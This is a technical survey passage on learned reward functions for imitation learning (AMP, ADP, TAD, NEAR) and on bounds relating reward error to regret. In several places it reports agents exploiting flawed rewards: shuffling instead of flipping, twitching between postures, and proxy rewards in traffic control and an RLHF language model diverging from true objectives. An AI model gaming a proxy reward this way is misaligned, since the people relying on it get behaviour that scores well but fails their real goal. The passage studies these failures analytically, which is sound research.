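The last term is a *gradient penalty*, with w = 10. It pushes the discriminator to be flat around the expert's transitions. Without it, the output may still slope upwards at a genuine expert transition because of approximation error, and an agent that has reached the expert's behaviour will then move past it. The reward is

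r = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

The reward is 1 for a transition with D = 1, 0.75 for D = 0, and 0 for D = −1. As in GAIL, the ideal discriminator is constant when the agent's transitions perfectly match the demonstrations, and here that constant is 0.

Removing the gradient penalty did more damage than any other change Peng and colleagues tried, causing large swings in performance during training and visible flaws in the final movements. Removing explicit velocity features also caused problems. The character sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling, even though two successive postures should in principle be enough to infer velocity.

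The dataset strongly affects what the agent can do. In one task, a humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom had to move in a given direction at a target speed between 1 and 5 metres per second. The agent earned 0.90 of the maximum task return with 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, but 0.46 with only walking clips and 0.63 with only running clips, because it couldn't match the full range of speeds. But the clips don't have to show the whole task. An agent trained on separate clips of walking and punching learned to walk up to a target and punch it, because the discriminator scores each transition separately and the task reward is higher when the agent combines the two behaviours.

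Peng and colleagues also tested the style reward alone by having characters imitate single clips. They compared AMP with motion tracking, which uses a hand-designed reward for matching the clip's posture at each moment. Tracking had the lower average pose error on 18 of 20 motions, but most of the gaps were small. For walking, the error was 0.018 metres with tracking and 0.030 with AMP. On the front flip, however, AMP's error was 0.425 metres, because the character learned to shuffle forwards without falling instead of flipping. Because AMP's reward is never negative, a character that stays upright in a mediocre style can receive more reward than one that attempts a flip and ends the episode with a fall.

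With large datasets, AMP tends to imitate only a few of the behaviours in them. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) describes this *mode collapse* as a continuing weakness of adversarial methods. A second weakness appears early in training, when the agent moves so poorly that the discriminator perfectly separates its movements from the expert's and the reward provides little guidance.

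### From pairs to windows: Adversarial Dynamics Priors

Two consecutive states cover only an instant. According to Li and colleagues, adversarial methods typically use windows of two to eight frames. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use eight frames in *ADP* to train humanoid robots that recover from pushes.

Their method, Adversarial Dynamics Priors, keeps AMP's form of loss and reward but changes the features. The discriminator receives the robot's centre-of-mass velocity, its angular momentum, the forces on its feet and whether each foot is touching the ground. It also receives the commanded velocity and the robot's deviation from it. Motion capture alone doesn't provide all of these quantities, so Lee and colleagues computed reference trajectories by optimising the movement of a simplified robot, a single rigid body with two contact points. These references include contact forces, which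 restores some of the information lost when the data contain only postures.

The total reward also contains a task reward and several regularisation terms. Lee and colleagues trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 degrees of freedom, and pushed the simulated robot from four directions, changing its velocity by 3 metres per second each time. The robot stayed up in 91.4% of trials with the new features, 73.4% with AMP and 5.5% when trained without reference data. It recovered in 2.48 seconds on average with the new features and 4.76 seconds with AMP. Another baseline used the same features and data but rewarded closeness to the average reference motions instead of using a discriminator, and succeeded in 14.1% of trials.

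The length of the window had a large effect:

| Frames in the window | Recovery from pushes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 49.2% |
| 8 | 91.4% |
| 16 | 33.6% |

A single frame can't capture the timing of a step. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop at 16 frames to the larger input and to timing differences between the simplified reference robot and the full one. A long window makes these differences easier to detect, so the discriminator can use them to tell the two robots apart even though they are unrelated to balance.

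The success rates have no reported spread across training runs, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. The AMP baseline trained on movements reconstructed from the optimised trajectories. This makes the comparison of features fairer, but it doesn't show how ADP would compare with AMP trained on high-quality motion capture. The tests on the physical robot were qualitative.

### TAD: single frames and no task reward

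In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) removed the task reward and gave the discriminator even less information. Their agent is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, a neural network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Its task is to put an object on a plate in simulation. The expert is a stronger model of the same kind, which may be available only through an interface that doesn't return its action probabilities.

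Zhu and Wang ran the expert once and saved 12,800 samples of its eight joint positions. The discriminator compares single samples from this fixed set with single samples from the agent, so its input doesn't include transitions. Its reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), the formula AIRL uses.

In the best run, the object reached the plate at some point in 76.6% of attempts, up from 26.2%, and was still there at the end in 58.6%, up from 20.3%. The expert scored 93.8% and 77.3%. In one attempt by an earlier version of the agent, the arm put the object on the plate, then grasped it again and took it away. Joint positions don't include the object's location, so the reward can't directly distinguish a successful placement from the same arm movement with an empty gripper. But the expert also lost some of its successes before the end, so the reward may not be the main cause of these losses.

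The less successful runs also show that the discriminator's accuracy does not reliably indicate how useful the reward is. In an early version that also used actions, the discriminator was 99.8% accurate, but the agent succeeded in only 25.4% of attempts, about the same as before training. A later version with joint positions and a less accurate discriminator had a similar success rate of 26.2%. Success rose to 68.8% when Zhu and Wang increased the policy's learning rate and kept the same discriminator design. Making more policy updates on each batch of data then raised it to a final 76.6%.

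These results cover one task, and Zhu and Wang did not repeat the training with different random seeds. They also did not train a clone on the same expert trajectories, so the experiment can't show whether training on the learned reward worked better than copying the expert.

### NEAR: a frozen reward learned from noise

AMP, ADP and TAD all update the reward while the agent trains. Diwan and colleagues tested how unstable this makes AMP. They trained a walking agent for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then froze its policy and kept training the discriminator. Although the agent's behaviour no longer changed, its rewards varied widely, especially for the less trained policies. When they retrained the discriminator to separate the frozen agent's transitions from the expert's, its accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations.

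Their alternative, Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR), finishes the reward before the agent starts training, and it needs no examples of the agent's behaviour.

The first step standardises the expert's transitions, each of which is a list of numbers, and adds Gaussian noise to them. The noise's standard deviation σ is chosen from 50 values running from 20 down to 0.01, each about 14% smaller than the one before. Large noise scatters the data over a wide region that should include the movements of an untrained agent. The smallest noise leaves the data almost unchanged.

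Next, a neural network learns an *energy function* e, which assigns a number to every transition. Physicists usually define energy so that likely states have low values, but Diwan and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a higher number means closer to the expert. The network learns by *denoising score matching*. For a clean transition x and its noisy copy x̃, training makes the slope of e at the noisy copy approximate

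(x − x̃) / σ²

which points from the noisy copy back to the clean original. Suppose that a feature always has the value 0 in the expert's data and noise with σ = 2 moves it to 4. The target slope is (0 − 4)/4 = −1, so e should rise as the feature falls back towards 0. With σ = 1 the target at the same point would be −4, which is much steeper.

In real data, many clean transitions could have produced the same noisy one, and the network learns the average of their slopes. This average equals the gradient of the noisy data's log probability density. The energy function therefore estimates that log density, up to a constant, and increases towards regions where expert transitions are common.

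The energy network is then frozen, and its output becomes the reward for an agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training starts at the largest noise scale. At each scale, the code records the average return over the first few policy updates. If the return later rises by more than a set percentage, training moves to the next smaller scale, and if it falls by more than that percentage, training moves back. This process, which Diwan and colleagues call *annealing*, is meant to provide a broad target at first and a more precise one as the agent improves.

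The implementation is simpler than this description suggests, because the network has one output, e(x), and the energy at each scale is e(x)/σ. Moving from σ = 20 to the next scale, about 17.1, therefore multiplies every energy by 1.17 and leaves the ranking of transitions unchanged. The reward becomes steeper, but its peak doesn't become narrower relative to its height. The scale still affects training because the code passes the reward r through tanh((r − r′)/10), where r′ is the highest average reward per step in the last three policy iterations. Because r′ changes during training, the reward the agent receives for a given transition also changes, even though the energy network doesn't.

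### NEAR against AMP

Diwan and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated humanoid with a 105-dimensional state. They trained each method five times on each of six sets of motion-capture clips, using only the learned reward.

*Pose error* is the average distance in metres between the agent's body parts and the expert's, after aligning the two motions in time. Lower is better. *Spectral arc length* measures smoothness and is more negative for jerkier motion. The best value here is the one closest to the expert's. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

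| Motion (clips) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Smoothness, NEAR | Smoothness, AMP | Smoothness, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.40 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 | −6.60 | −8.10 | −12.28 |
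| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

NEAR and AMP tie on pose error for walking, and NEAR's advantage on running is much smaller than the variation between its training runs. AMP has the lower pose error on the other four sets. Its lead is largest on the two single-clip motions, and on the spin kick that lead clearly exceeds the variation between training runs. Diwan and colleagues explain that NEAR has to estimate the whole distribution of expert transitions, which is difficult with one clip, while AMP's discriminator only has to tell two sets of data apart.

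NEAR's smoothness is closer to the expert's on four of the six motions, but this measure can be misleading on its own. On the mummy walk, NEAR matches the expert's smoothness almost exactly (−4.72 against −4.71) but moves much too slowly, averaging 0.33 metres per second against the expert's 0.73. Pose error doesn't penalise this slowness directly, because it measures positions relative to the body and allows for differences in timing. On ordinary walking, NEAR does better, averaging 1.25 metres per second, compared with 1.31 for the expert and 1.87 for AMP.

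The scores reflect each agent near its best. To evaluate each policy, Diwan and colleagues ran it from thousands of starting postures and kept the 20 trajectories with the highest reward, so an agent that often falls could still score well.

In three further experiments, the agent also received a task reward for reaching a target. NEAR earned a higher task return than AMP when walking to the target (2.75 against 2.23) and when running to it (1.74 against −0.15). When the agent also had to punch the target, AMP scored slightly higher (3.85 against 3.60), though NEAR's returns varied widely between runs. The frozen reward also adds some training time. On the walking data, NEAR took about 25 minutes to train, including 10 for the energy network, compared with 18 for AMP.

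### What annealing and the task reward contributed

Diwan and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with the noise fixed at σ ≈ 9.21 instead of annealed, and with a task reward added to the learned one. The table gives the pose errors.

| Noise scale | Reward | Walking | Running | Crane pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed | learned only | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.94 ± 0.15 |
| Fixed | learned only | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 0.62 ± 0.18 | 1.38 ± 0.80 |
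| Annealed | learned + task | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 1.33 ± 0.21 |
| Fixed | learned + task | 0.42 ± 0.02 | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 1.23 ± 0.07 |

Annealing made almost no difference to walking and running. It helped with the crane pose when the agent trained only on the learned reward, but results at the fixed scale varied so much that five runs are weak evidence of a benefit. With the task reward included, the fixed scale did slightly better.

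Late in training, annealing also often caused the return to drop after a change of scale. Diwan and colleagues suggest that this happens because the new energy function is poorly defined for some of the agent's transitions. Rescaling could also contribute, since multiplying a negative energy by 1.17 lowers it even if the agent's movement stays the same.

The task reward lowered the pose error on walking and running and made results much more consistent across runs. For these motions, it rewarded the agent for staying up and moving forwards, which the expert also did. But it also moved the agent's speed away from the expert's. With annealing, adding the task reward raised the running agent's speed from 3.52 to 4.86 metres per second, while the expert ran at 3.55. For the crane pose, the task reward was 1 at every step regardless of posture, and adding it to the annealed reward increased the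 pose error from 0.94 to 1.33.

Some later work keeps the frozen reward and drops the annealing. Mu and colleagues' Score-Matching Motion Prior (2025) uses a frozen denoising network to evaluate the agent's motion at a fixed set of noise levels. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds a small trainable component to it that adapts the reward to the context.

### What transitions leave undetermined

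Even a perfect record of the expert's transitions may be consistent with several ways of acting. Yang and colleagues point to robot hands with redundant joints, where countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose. Similarly, a humanoid standing with both feet planted can press them apart gently or hard without moving, as long as friction holds them in place.

Suppose two actions, gentle and hard, produce the same transition, and the expert chooses the gentle one 90% of the time. An agent that chooses each half the time matches the expert's transitions exactly, but the inverse dynamics disagreement is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A reward based only on transitions can't correct this disagreement. The humanoid's true reward penalizes effort, so the agent would lose some true return even if its movement looked identical to the expert's.

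*Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023) describes the missing information as the difference between two inverse models. The agent can learn the environment's model, which includes every action that could produce a transition, through trial and error. To learn the expert's model, which includes only the actions the expert would choose, the agent must see some of those actions.

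To reduce the disagreement, Yang and colleagues add a bonus for randomness in the agent's actions and variety in the states it visits. They proved that once the transitions match, the disagreement is at most a constant minus the combined entropy of the actions and states. In the example, an agent that always pushed hard would have a disagreement of 2.30, and one that always pushed gently would have 0.11. Choosing at random gives 0.51 whichever action the expert prefers, so it avoids the worst case but doesn't reveal the expert's preference. On seven control tasks, the method consistently outperformed others that learn without the expert's actions.

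The direction of a movement can also be ambiguous. Diwan and colleagues found that agents tended to settle on poor solutions when the data contained equal numbers of forward and backward transitions (s to s′ and s′ to s). They say this affects both NEAR and AMP but give no measurements. A plausible example is an arm that swings up and down through the same postures. If the reward scores each transition separately, an agent can earn a high reward by twitching back and forth between two neighbouring postures without completing the swing. Longer windows would make the twitch easier to distinguish from the swing. Velocity features would also help, because the arm's velocity at a given posture differs on the way up and on the way down.

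A frozen reward can also lead the agent to make movements in the wrong proportions. Suppose an expert's data are 60% standing and 40% kicking, and the reward is the logarithm of these frequencies. An agent that reproduces the mixture averages 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67 per step, while an agent that only stands gets ln 0.6 = −0.51, which is higher. NEAR's energy function has the same problem, because it estimates a log density and doesn't fall when the agent overuses a movement. AMP's and GAIL's rewards do fall in that case. NEAR's slow mummy walk is consistent with this problem, although its speed varied so much between runs (0.33 ± 0.40) that some may have failed to learn.

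## How much performance does a given reward error cost?

If a humanoid's learned reward is wrong about speed or effort, the humanoid may walk too slowly or press its feet apart harder than the expert did, and so earn less true return. A short derivation gives an upper bound on this loss, whatever method produced the reward. The bound depends on how large the error is and where the agent and the best policy encounter it.

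### The regret inequality

Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned reward, and e = r̂ − r the reward error. A policy π has return J(π) under the true reward and Ĵ(π) under the learned reward. The best policy under the true reward is π*. The agent's policy is π̂, which we assume for now is exactly optimal under the learned reward.

Regret is J(π*) − J(π̂). Adding and subtracting the learned returns of both policies gives three brackets:

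regret = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher learned return than π̂. Dropping it leaves

regret ≤ [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] − [Ĵ(π*) − J(π*)]

Each remaining bracket compares the learned and true returns of a single policy. A return is the average reward over the policy's occupancy, divided by 1 − γ, and changing the reward doesn't change the occupancy of a fixed policy. Each bracket is therefore that policy's average reward error divided by 1 − γ. With E_π[e] for the average of e over the occupancy of π,

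regret ≤ (E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]) / (1 − γ)

The agent can lose return when the learned reward is too high where the agent goes, or too low where the best policy would go. If it is too high by the same average amount in both places, the agent loses nothing.

Real training rarely finds the exact optimum. If the agent's learned return is δ below the highest possible, the middle bracket can be as large as δ, so the bound becomes

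regret ≤ (E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]) / (1 − γ) + δ

This extra term can be large. Arulkumaran and Lillrank's Walker2D agent earned less than half of the demonstrations' return even when it trained on the true reward. Because e was zero in that case, the whole shortfall came from optimisation.

*Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) gives an exact formula for regret. It takes the gap in long-term value between the best action and the chosen action, averages it over the agent's occupancy, and divides by 1 − γ, as before. The formula covers only the states the agent visits, but it requires the true long-term values, which are unknown when the reward is hidden.

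### The worst case, and how close an agent can come to it

Suppose that no error is larger than ε in either direction. The agent's average error is then at most ε and the best policy's is at least −ε, so

regret ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2. The highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the agent loses at most 2% of the maximum. At γ = 0.999, the bound rises to 20 and the maximum to 1,000, so the loss is still at most 2%.

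To see how close an agent can come to this bound, suppose a robot must choose between two routes and stick with its choice. The true reward is 0.52 per step on route A and 0.50 on route B, with γ = 0.99.

| Error on A | Error on B | Learned reward, A | Learned reward, B | Actual loss | Bound 2ε/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.009 | +0.009 | 0.511 | 0.509 | 0 | 1.8 |
| −0.011 | +0.011 | 0.509 | 0.511 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
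| +0.300 | +0.300 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0 | 60 |

In the second row, errors of 0.011 make route B score higher under the learned reward. The agent takes B and loses 0.02 per step, or 2.0 in total, against a bound of 2.2. The difference of 0.2 is B's lead under the learned reward, which is the middle bracket dropped from the derivation.

The loss also rises abruptly. It stays at zero until the errors reach 0.01, half the true gap between the routes, and then jumps to 2.0. A slightly less accurate reward can therefore produce a very different policy.

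The worst-case bound assumes a small error at every state and action, including those absent from the training data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects this assumption because, in many realistic cases, the training reward can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### Errors that cost nothing

The third row of the table shows a constant offset. Adding c to every reward raises the average error of both policies by c, and these increases cancel in the regret inequality. The cancellation requires episodes of fixed length.

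Potential shaping cancels for a similar reason. Its discounted sum over an endless episode depends only on the starting state, and both policies start from the same distribution of states, so shaping changes their expected returns by the same amount. The error at a single step can therefore be much larger than the true reward without causing any regret.

Multiplying the reward by a positive number k is harmless too, although the error is then (k − 1)r, which is generally different for different policies. Substituting it into the inequality gives

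regret ≤ −(k − 1) × regret

and therefore k × regret ≤ 0. Regret can't be negative, so for positive k it must be zero. For negative k the inequality permits any regret, as it should, because the agent would then seek the lowest true return.

Algorithms that add a bonus for random actions are a practical exception. Doubling the reward halves the relative weight of that bonus, so the trained policy becomes less random.

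An offset that depends on the state but not on the action is harmless only in one-step problems. In a longer task, actions determine which states come next. If a learned reward adds 0.5 whenever the humanoid is on the floor, the ranking of actions by immediate reward stays the same in every posture, but falling may now be worthwhile.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study the one-step case, in which the agent makes a single choice among several actions in each context. They compare fitting the observed rewards directly with fitting the differences between rewards in the same context. For a finite set of candidate reward functions, their error bound for direct fitting includes a term for any offset the candidates can't represent, and more data doesn't remove that term. Fitting differences removes it because the offset cancels. With linear reward functions, however,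 differences can be noisier to estimate, so neither method is always better.

Because of these harmless transformations, a large raw difference between two rewards is weak evidence of regret, and a useful distance between rewards has to ignore differences the transformations cause.

### Why a small average error promises little

Training a reward network reduces its average error over the training data, but this puts no useful limit on its largest error. As the agent learns, it visits different states and actions, so different reward errors affect it. To relate the average error on the data to the error where the agent goes, let μ be the distribution of states and actions in the reward's training data. The *coverage ratio* C of a policy is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a), where d is the policy's occupancy, the distribution of states and actions it visits. C is infinite if the policy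 visits a state-action pair that the data never contain.

Rewriting the policy's average error in terms of the training data gives

E_π[|e|] = Σ d(s, a) |e(s, a)| = Σ (d(s, a)/μ(s, a)) × μ(s, a) |e(s, a)| ≤ C × E_μ[|e|]

The sums run over all states and actions, and become integrals when these are continuous. Applying this to both policies in the regret inequality yields

regret ≤ (C_agent + C_best) × E_μ[|e|] / (1 − γ)

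If the mean error on the training data is 0.001 and the agent's ratio is 1,000, the agent's average error can be as large as 1, the full range of the reward. At γ = 0.99, an error of that size adds 100 to the bound, which is the highest possible return, so the bound gives no useful guarantee.

A reward error in a single posture can cause such a failure. Suppose 0.1% of the training data show a robot lying on its back, where the true reward is 0 and the learned reward is 1. The learned reward is exact everywhere else, so the mean error is 0.001. If walking gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the robot starts on its back, the agent stays there and loses a return of 90. The agent's coverage ratio is 1/0.001, or 1,000.

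A less extreme measure of coverage doesn't avoid the problem. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses language models trained on learned rewards. It bounds the difference between a policy's value under the learned reward and its value under the true reward by the root-mean-square reward error on the training data, multiplied by the root-mean-square density ratio. In the robot example the root-mean-square ratio is only about 32, but the root-mean-square error is about 0.032, far higher than the mean error of 0.001, so the product is again 1.

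Tang and colleagues can also separate a mismatch in the prompts from a mismatch in the responses, because the model's answer to one prompt doesn't change which prompt comes next. A humanoid's actions determine its later states, so training the policy can worsen coverage of both states and actions.

For rewards learned from expert data, the two coverage ratios usually differ greatly. If the expert is nearly optimal and the dataset is large, the best policy's ratio should be close to 1. The agent's ratio is the main concern, because the agent goes wherever the learned reward is highest. Lee and colleagues define one coefficient for the best policy and another for all policies that would score highest under some candidate reward. Suppose the policy that collected the data chose the best action half the time and a poor action once in 1,000. The first coefficient is 2, but if the poor action scores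 highest under any candidate reward, the second is at least 1,000.

Some offline learning guarantees require only that the best policy's ratio be finite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the number of samples needed then grows in proportion to this ratio, and that if the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. These guarantees depend on algorithms designed to be pessimistic about poorly covered actions, so they don't apply to an agent that simply maximises a learned reward.

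*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate the best policy's ratio exactly, because the best policy is unknown. The agent's ratio is easier to estimate, since researchers can run the agent and compare its states with the data. A discriminator makes a similar comparison between the agent and the expert. If an optimal discriminator outputs D = 0.001 for a state and action, the agent visits that pair 999 times as often as the expert.

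If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, effort and slope, exact states may not need to recur, because it can be enough for the data to vary in each feature. But the weight on slope can't be estimated from recordings made only on level ground. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) states the general limit that if the data lack a feature direction that the best policy uses, no choice of which examples to label can recover it.

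Laidlaw and colleagues show that a reward can be accurate on existing data but lead to poor performance after training. They tested four realistic settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and a language model trained from human feedback. In each, the training reward correlated with the true reward on an initial policy's behaviour. In traffic control, for example, the training reward was average vehicle speed, while the true objective was a low total commute time. Maximising the training reward broke the correlation, and the resulting policy earned less true reward than the initial one. Several of these settings came from a benchmark of known failures, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs.

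### Errors in the model of the expert

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the reward error by the error in estimating the expert's action probabilities plus the error in estimating long-term values. The first term includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ) and coverage coefficients. Converting reward error into regret can introduce another factor of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the two factors multiply to 10,000, although both worst cases would have to occur together.

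Even with unlimited data, the learned reward can be wrong if the method makes a wrong assumption about how the expert's actions depend on the reward. Maximum-likelihood methods, for instance, assume that the expert chooses better actions more often, but a person may misjudge the physics or care too little about later rewards.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much errors in the assumed model of the human affect the inferred reward. They first show that for any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model, they can construct a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the model in every state, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two possible parameter settings, even though the recorded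 actions are the demonstrator's most likely choices.

The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and high actions are rewarding when a parameter θ is near 1. Under the assumed model, a single recorded action of 1 leads to the inference that θ is near 1. But θ may be near 0, and the person may greatly overvalue a tiny range of actions next to 1. If that range is narrow enough, the assumed model hardly differs on average from the person's actual behaviour, but the only data point falls inside the range. Hong and colleagues consider this case contrived, since the person would have to strongly favour one exact action over almost identical ones.

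Their second result is more reassuring. Write π_H for the human's policy, π_M for the assumed model, θ for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Under the assumptions below,

E[‖θ̃ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E_s[ KL(π_H ‖ π_M) ]

The right side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states the human visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the parameters change.

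With unlimited data, the model's average log likelihood is highest at θ̃, and the curvature assumption makes it at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ‖² lower at θ. The human's own policy has a higher average log likelihood than the model at θ, by exactly the divergence, and no model can do better than that policy. Therefore (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ‖² is at most the divergence.

The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. To halve that limit on the typical error, the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value, 0.005.

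The curvature assumption, *strong log-concavity*, requires that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation task that violates this, where moving up is best at low and high parameter values but not in between. They also assume that the data determine the parameters uniquely, so the bound doesn't cover cases where different rewards explain the same behaviour. They define the true parameters as those the correct human model would infer from the same dataset, so the bound also excludes error from having few demonstrations.

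For specific biases, the constants can be very large. If the human misjudges the transition probabilities by at most Δ, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ/(1 − γ)². With five actions, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, the bound is 1,000, which is too large to be informative.

Their experiments were more encouraging than these constants. In three gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the policies, without sudden jumps. In the gridworlds, the unknown parameter was the reward for reaching a goal, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk or undervalued later rewards. In Lunar Lander, the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the demonstrators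 misjudged the engines' power or were still learning.

Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a policy from the pooled play and treated it as the true human, then changed the assumed model in steps from a near-optimal policy to this clone. The reward error fell as the model approached the clone. It had to be small once the two matched, so the useful finding is that it didn't rise sharply in between. Each experiment inferred only one number, so the results are weak evidence about a neural reward with thousands of weights.

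The study bounds the error in the parameters rather than the regret because learned rewards are often used to train agents in new environments, some of which can greatly amplify a small error. In a known environment, the regret inequality can turn this bound into a bound on regret, but only if similar parameters give similar rewards. For the lander, a small error in the pad's position could make the agent land beside the pad and miss most of the reward.

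### Reward error and dynamics error

Some agents also have to learn how their actions change the world, which adds another source of regret. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) separates the two sources for an agent that has expert demonstrations and can act in the environment without seeing rewards. In each round, the agent collects a trajectory and updates a learned reward to widen the gap between the expert's return and its own. It also keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the observed transitions well, then chooses the policy and model that together give the highest predicted return under the learned reward.

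Li and colleagues measure regret against the expert, using whichever reward in the allowed set makes the agent look worst. Let r be that reward, r_k the learned reward in round k, and G(r) the expert's return minus the agent's under r. Then

G(r) = [G(r) − G(r_k)] + G(r_k)

The first term, the *reward error* term, is the sum of e = r_k − r over an episode for the agent, minus the same sum for the expert. It has the same form as the right side of the regret inequality, but with the expert in place of the best policy and a sum over a finite episode in place of the discounted average.

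The second term is the *policy error*, which is how far the agent falls short of the expert under the reward it trained on. The true physics is very likely among the models that the agent keeps, so the return the agent predicts for its policy is at least the expert's return under r_k. The policy error is therefore no larger than the gap between that predicted return and the policy's return in the real environment. Both returns use the same policy and reward, so they differ only because of error in the physics model.

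The bounds on both terms are called *second-order* because they shrink when returns vary less between episodes. In general, the number of demonstrations needed to come within a tolerance t of the expert grows as 1/t², so halving the tolerance requires four times as many. If the expert's return doesn't vary, the number grows only as 1/t. Li and colleagues also construct a family of tasks on which any algorithm needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the variance divided by t², so no method can improve on that dependence in general.

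When the physics is random, cloning can need fewer demonstrations than Li and colleagues' method. If the expert always chooses the same action in a given state, cloning needs demonstrations in proportion to 1/t even with random physics. Their method needs them in proportion to 1/t², because it has to match which states the expert reaches. Their method has the advantage when the set of plausible rewards is small. They tested this in a 9 × 9 gridworld by forcing blocks of neighbouring cells to share one reward value. Learning a reward worked about as well as cloning when there were many separate values, and much better when there were fewer.

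The guarantees are loose at realistic sample sizes. With 64 demonstrations, a million candidate rewards, 95% confidence and returns between 0 and 1, limited expert data adds about 0.38 to the reward-error bound at zero variance and about 1.13 at the highest possible variance. The second figure exceeds the largest possible regret, which is 1.

The method performed much better in practice. With 64 expert trajectories and three random seeds, a neural-network version averaged 5,816 on Humanoid, compared with 5,885 for the expert, 343 for cloning and 1,614 for GAIL. On Hopper and Walker2d it scored about the same as OPT-AIL, an earlier adversarial method, but needed less than half as many environment steps. The size of its lead over GAIL is uncertain, because Zeng and colleagues' version of GAIL scored 3,016 on Humanoid with a single trajectory. Li and colleagues didn't measure reward error and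 dynamics error separately on these tasks, so we can't tell from the scores which of the two caused the remaining losses.

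## Why can reward error do more damage in high-dimensional control?

The regret inequality contains no term for the number of dimensions. A humanoid with 17 action dimensions loses return for the same reason as a hopper with 3. Extra dimensions can still increase the loss, because the learned reward can be wrong in more directions and the agent can search more actions for a large error during training. Two invented examples illustrate these effects. In both, the agent makes a single choice, which exactly maximizes the learned reward.

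### A smooth error

Let the action a be a list of d numbers, and let the true reward be −|a|², minus the sum of their squares. The best action is all zeros, with a reward of 0. The learned reward has the right shape but a slight tilt:

r̂(a) = −|a|² + ε w·a

Here w·a stands for w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … over all d dimensions. Each entry of w is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε sets the strength of the tilt. Along dimension i the slope of the learned reward is −2aᵢ + εwᵢ, which is zero at aᵢ = εwᵢ/2. The agent chooses that value in every dimension and loses ε²wᵢ²/4 of true reward in each. Since wᵢ² averages 1,

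expected loss = ε²d/4

Each extra dimension adds a small mistake of the same expected size, so the loss grows with the number of dimensions. With ε = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 for one dimension, 0.17 for 17 and 0.28 for 28.

This calculation keeps the error per dimension fixed, so the total reward error also grows with d. In practice, researchers are more likely to know the overall error on a set of data. Suppose the actions in the data vary independently around zero, with standard deviation s in each dimension. The mean squared reward error is then ε²s²d on average. Writing m for its square root and replacing ε²d with m²/s² gives

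expected loss = m²/(4s²)

The loss now depends on the spread of the data instead of the number of dimensions. With m = 0.1, the loss is 0.01 if s = 0.5 but 0.25 if s = 0.1, so data five times narrower lead to 25 times the loss. A steep tilt can go unnoticed in narrow data because it produces only small errors over such a short range. Expert demonstrations are often narrow because good experts rarely try bad actions.

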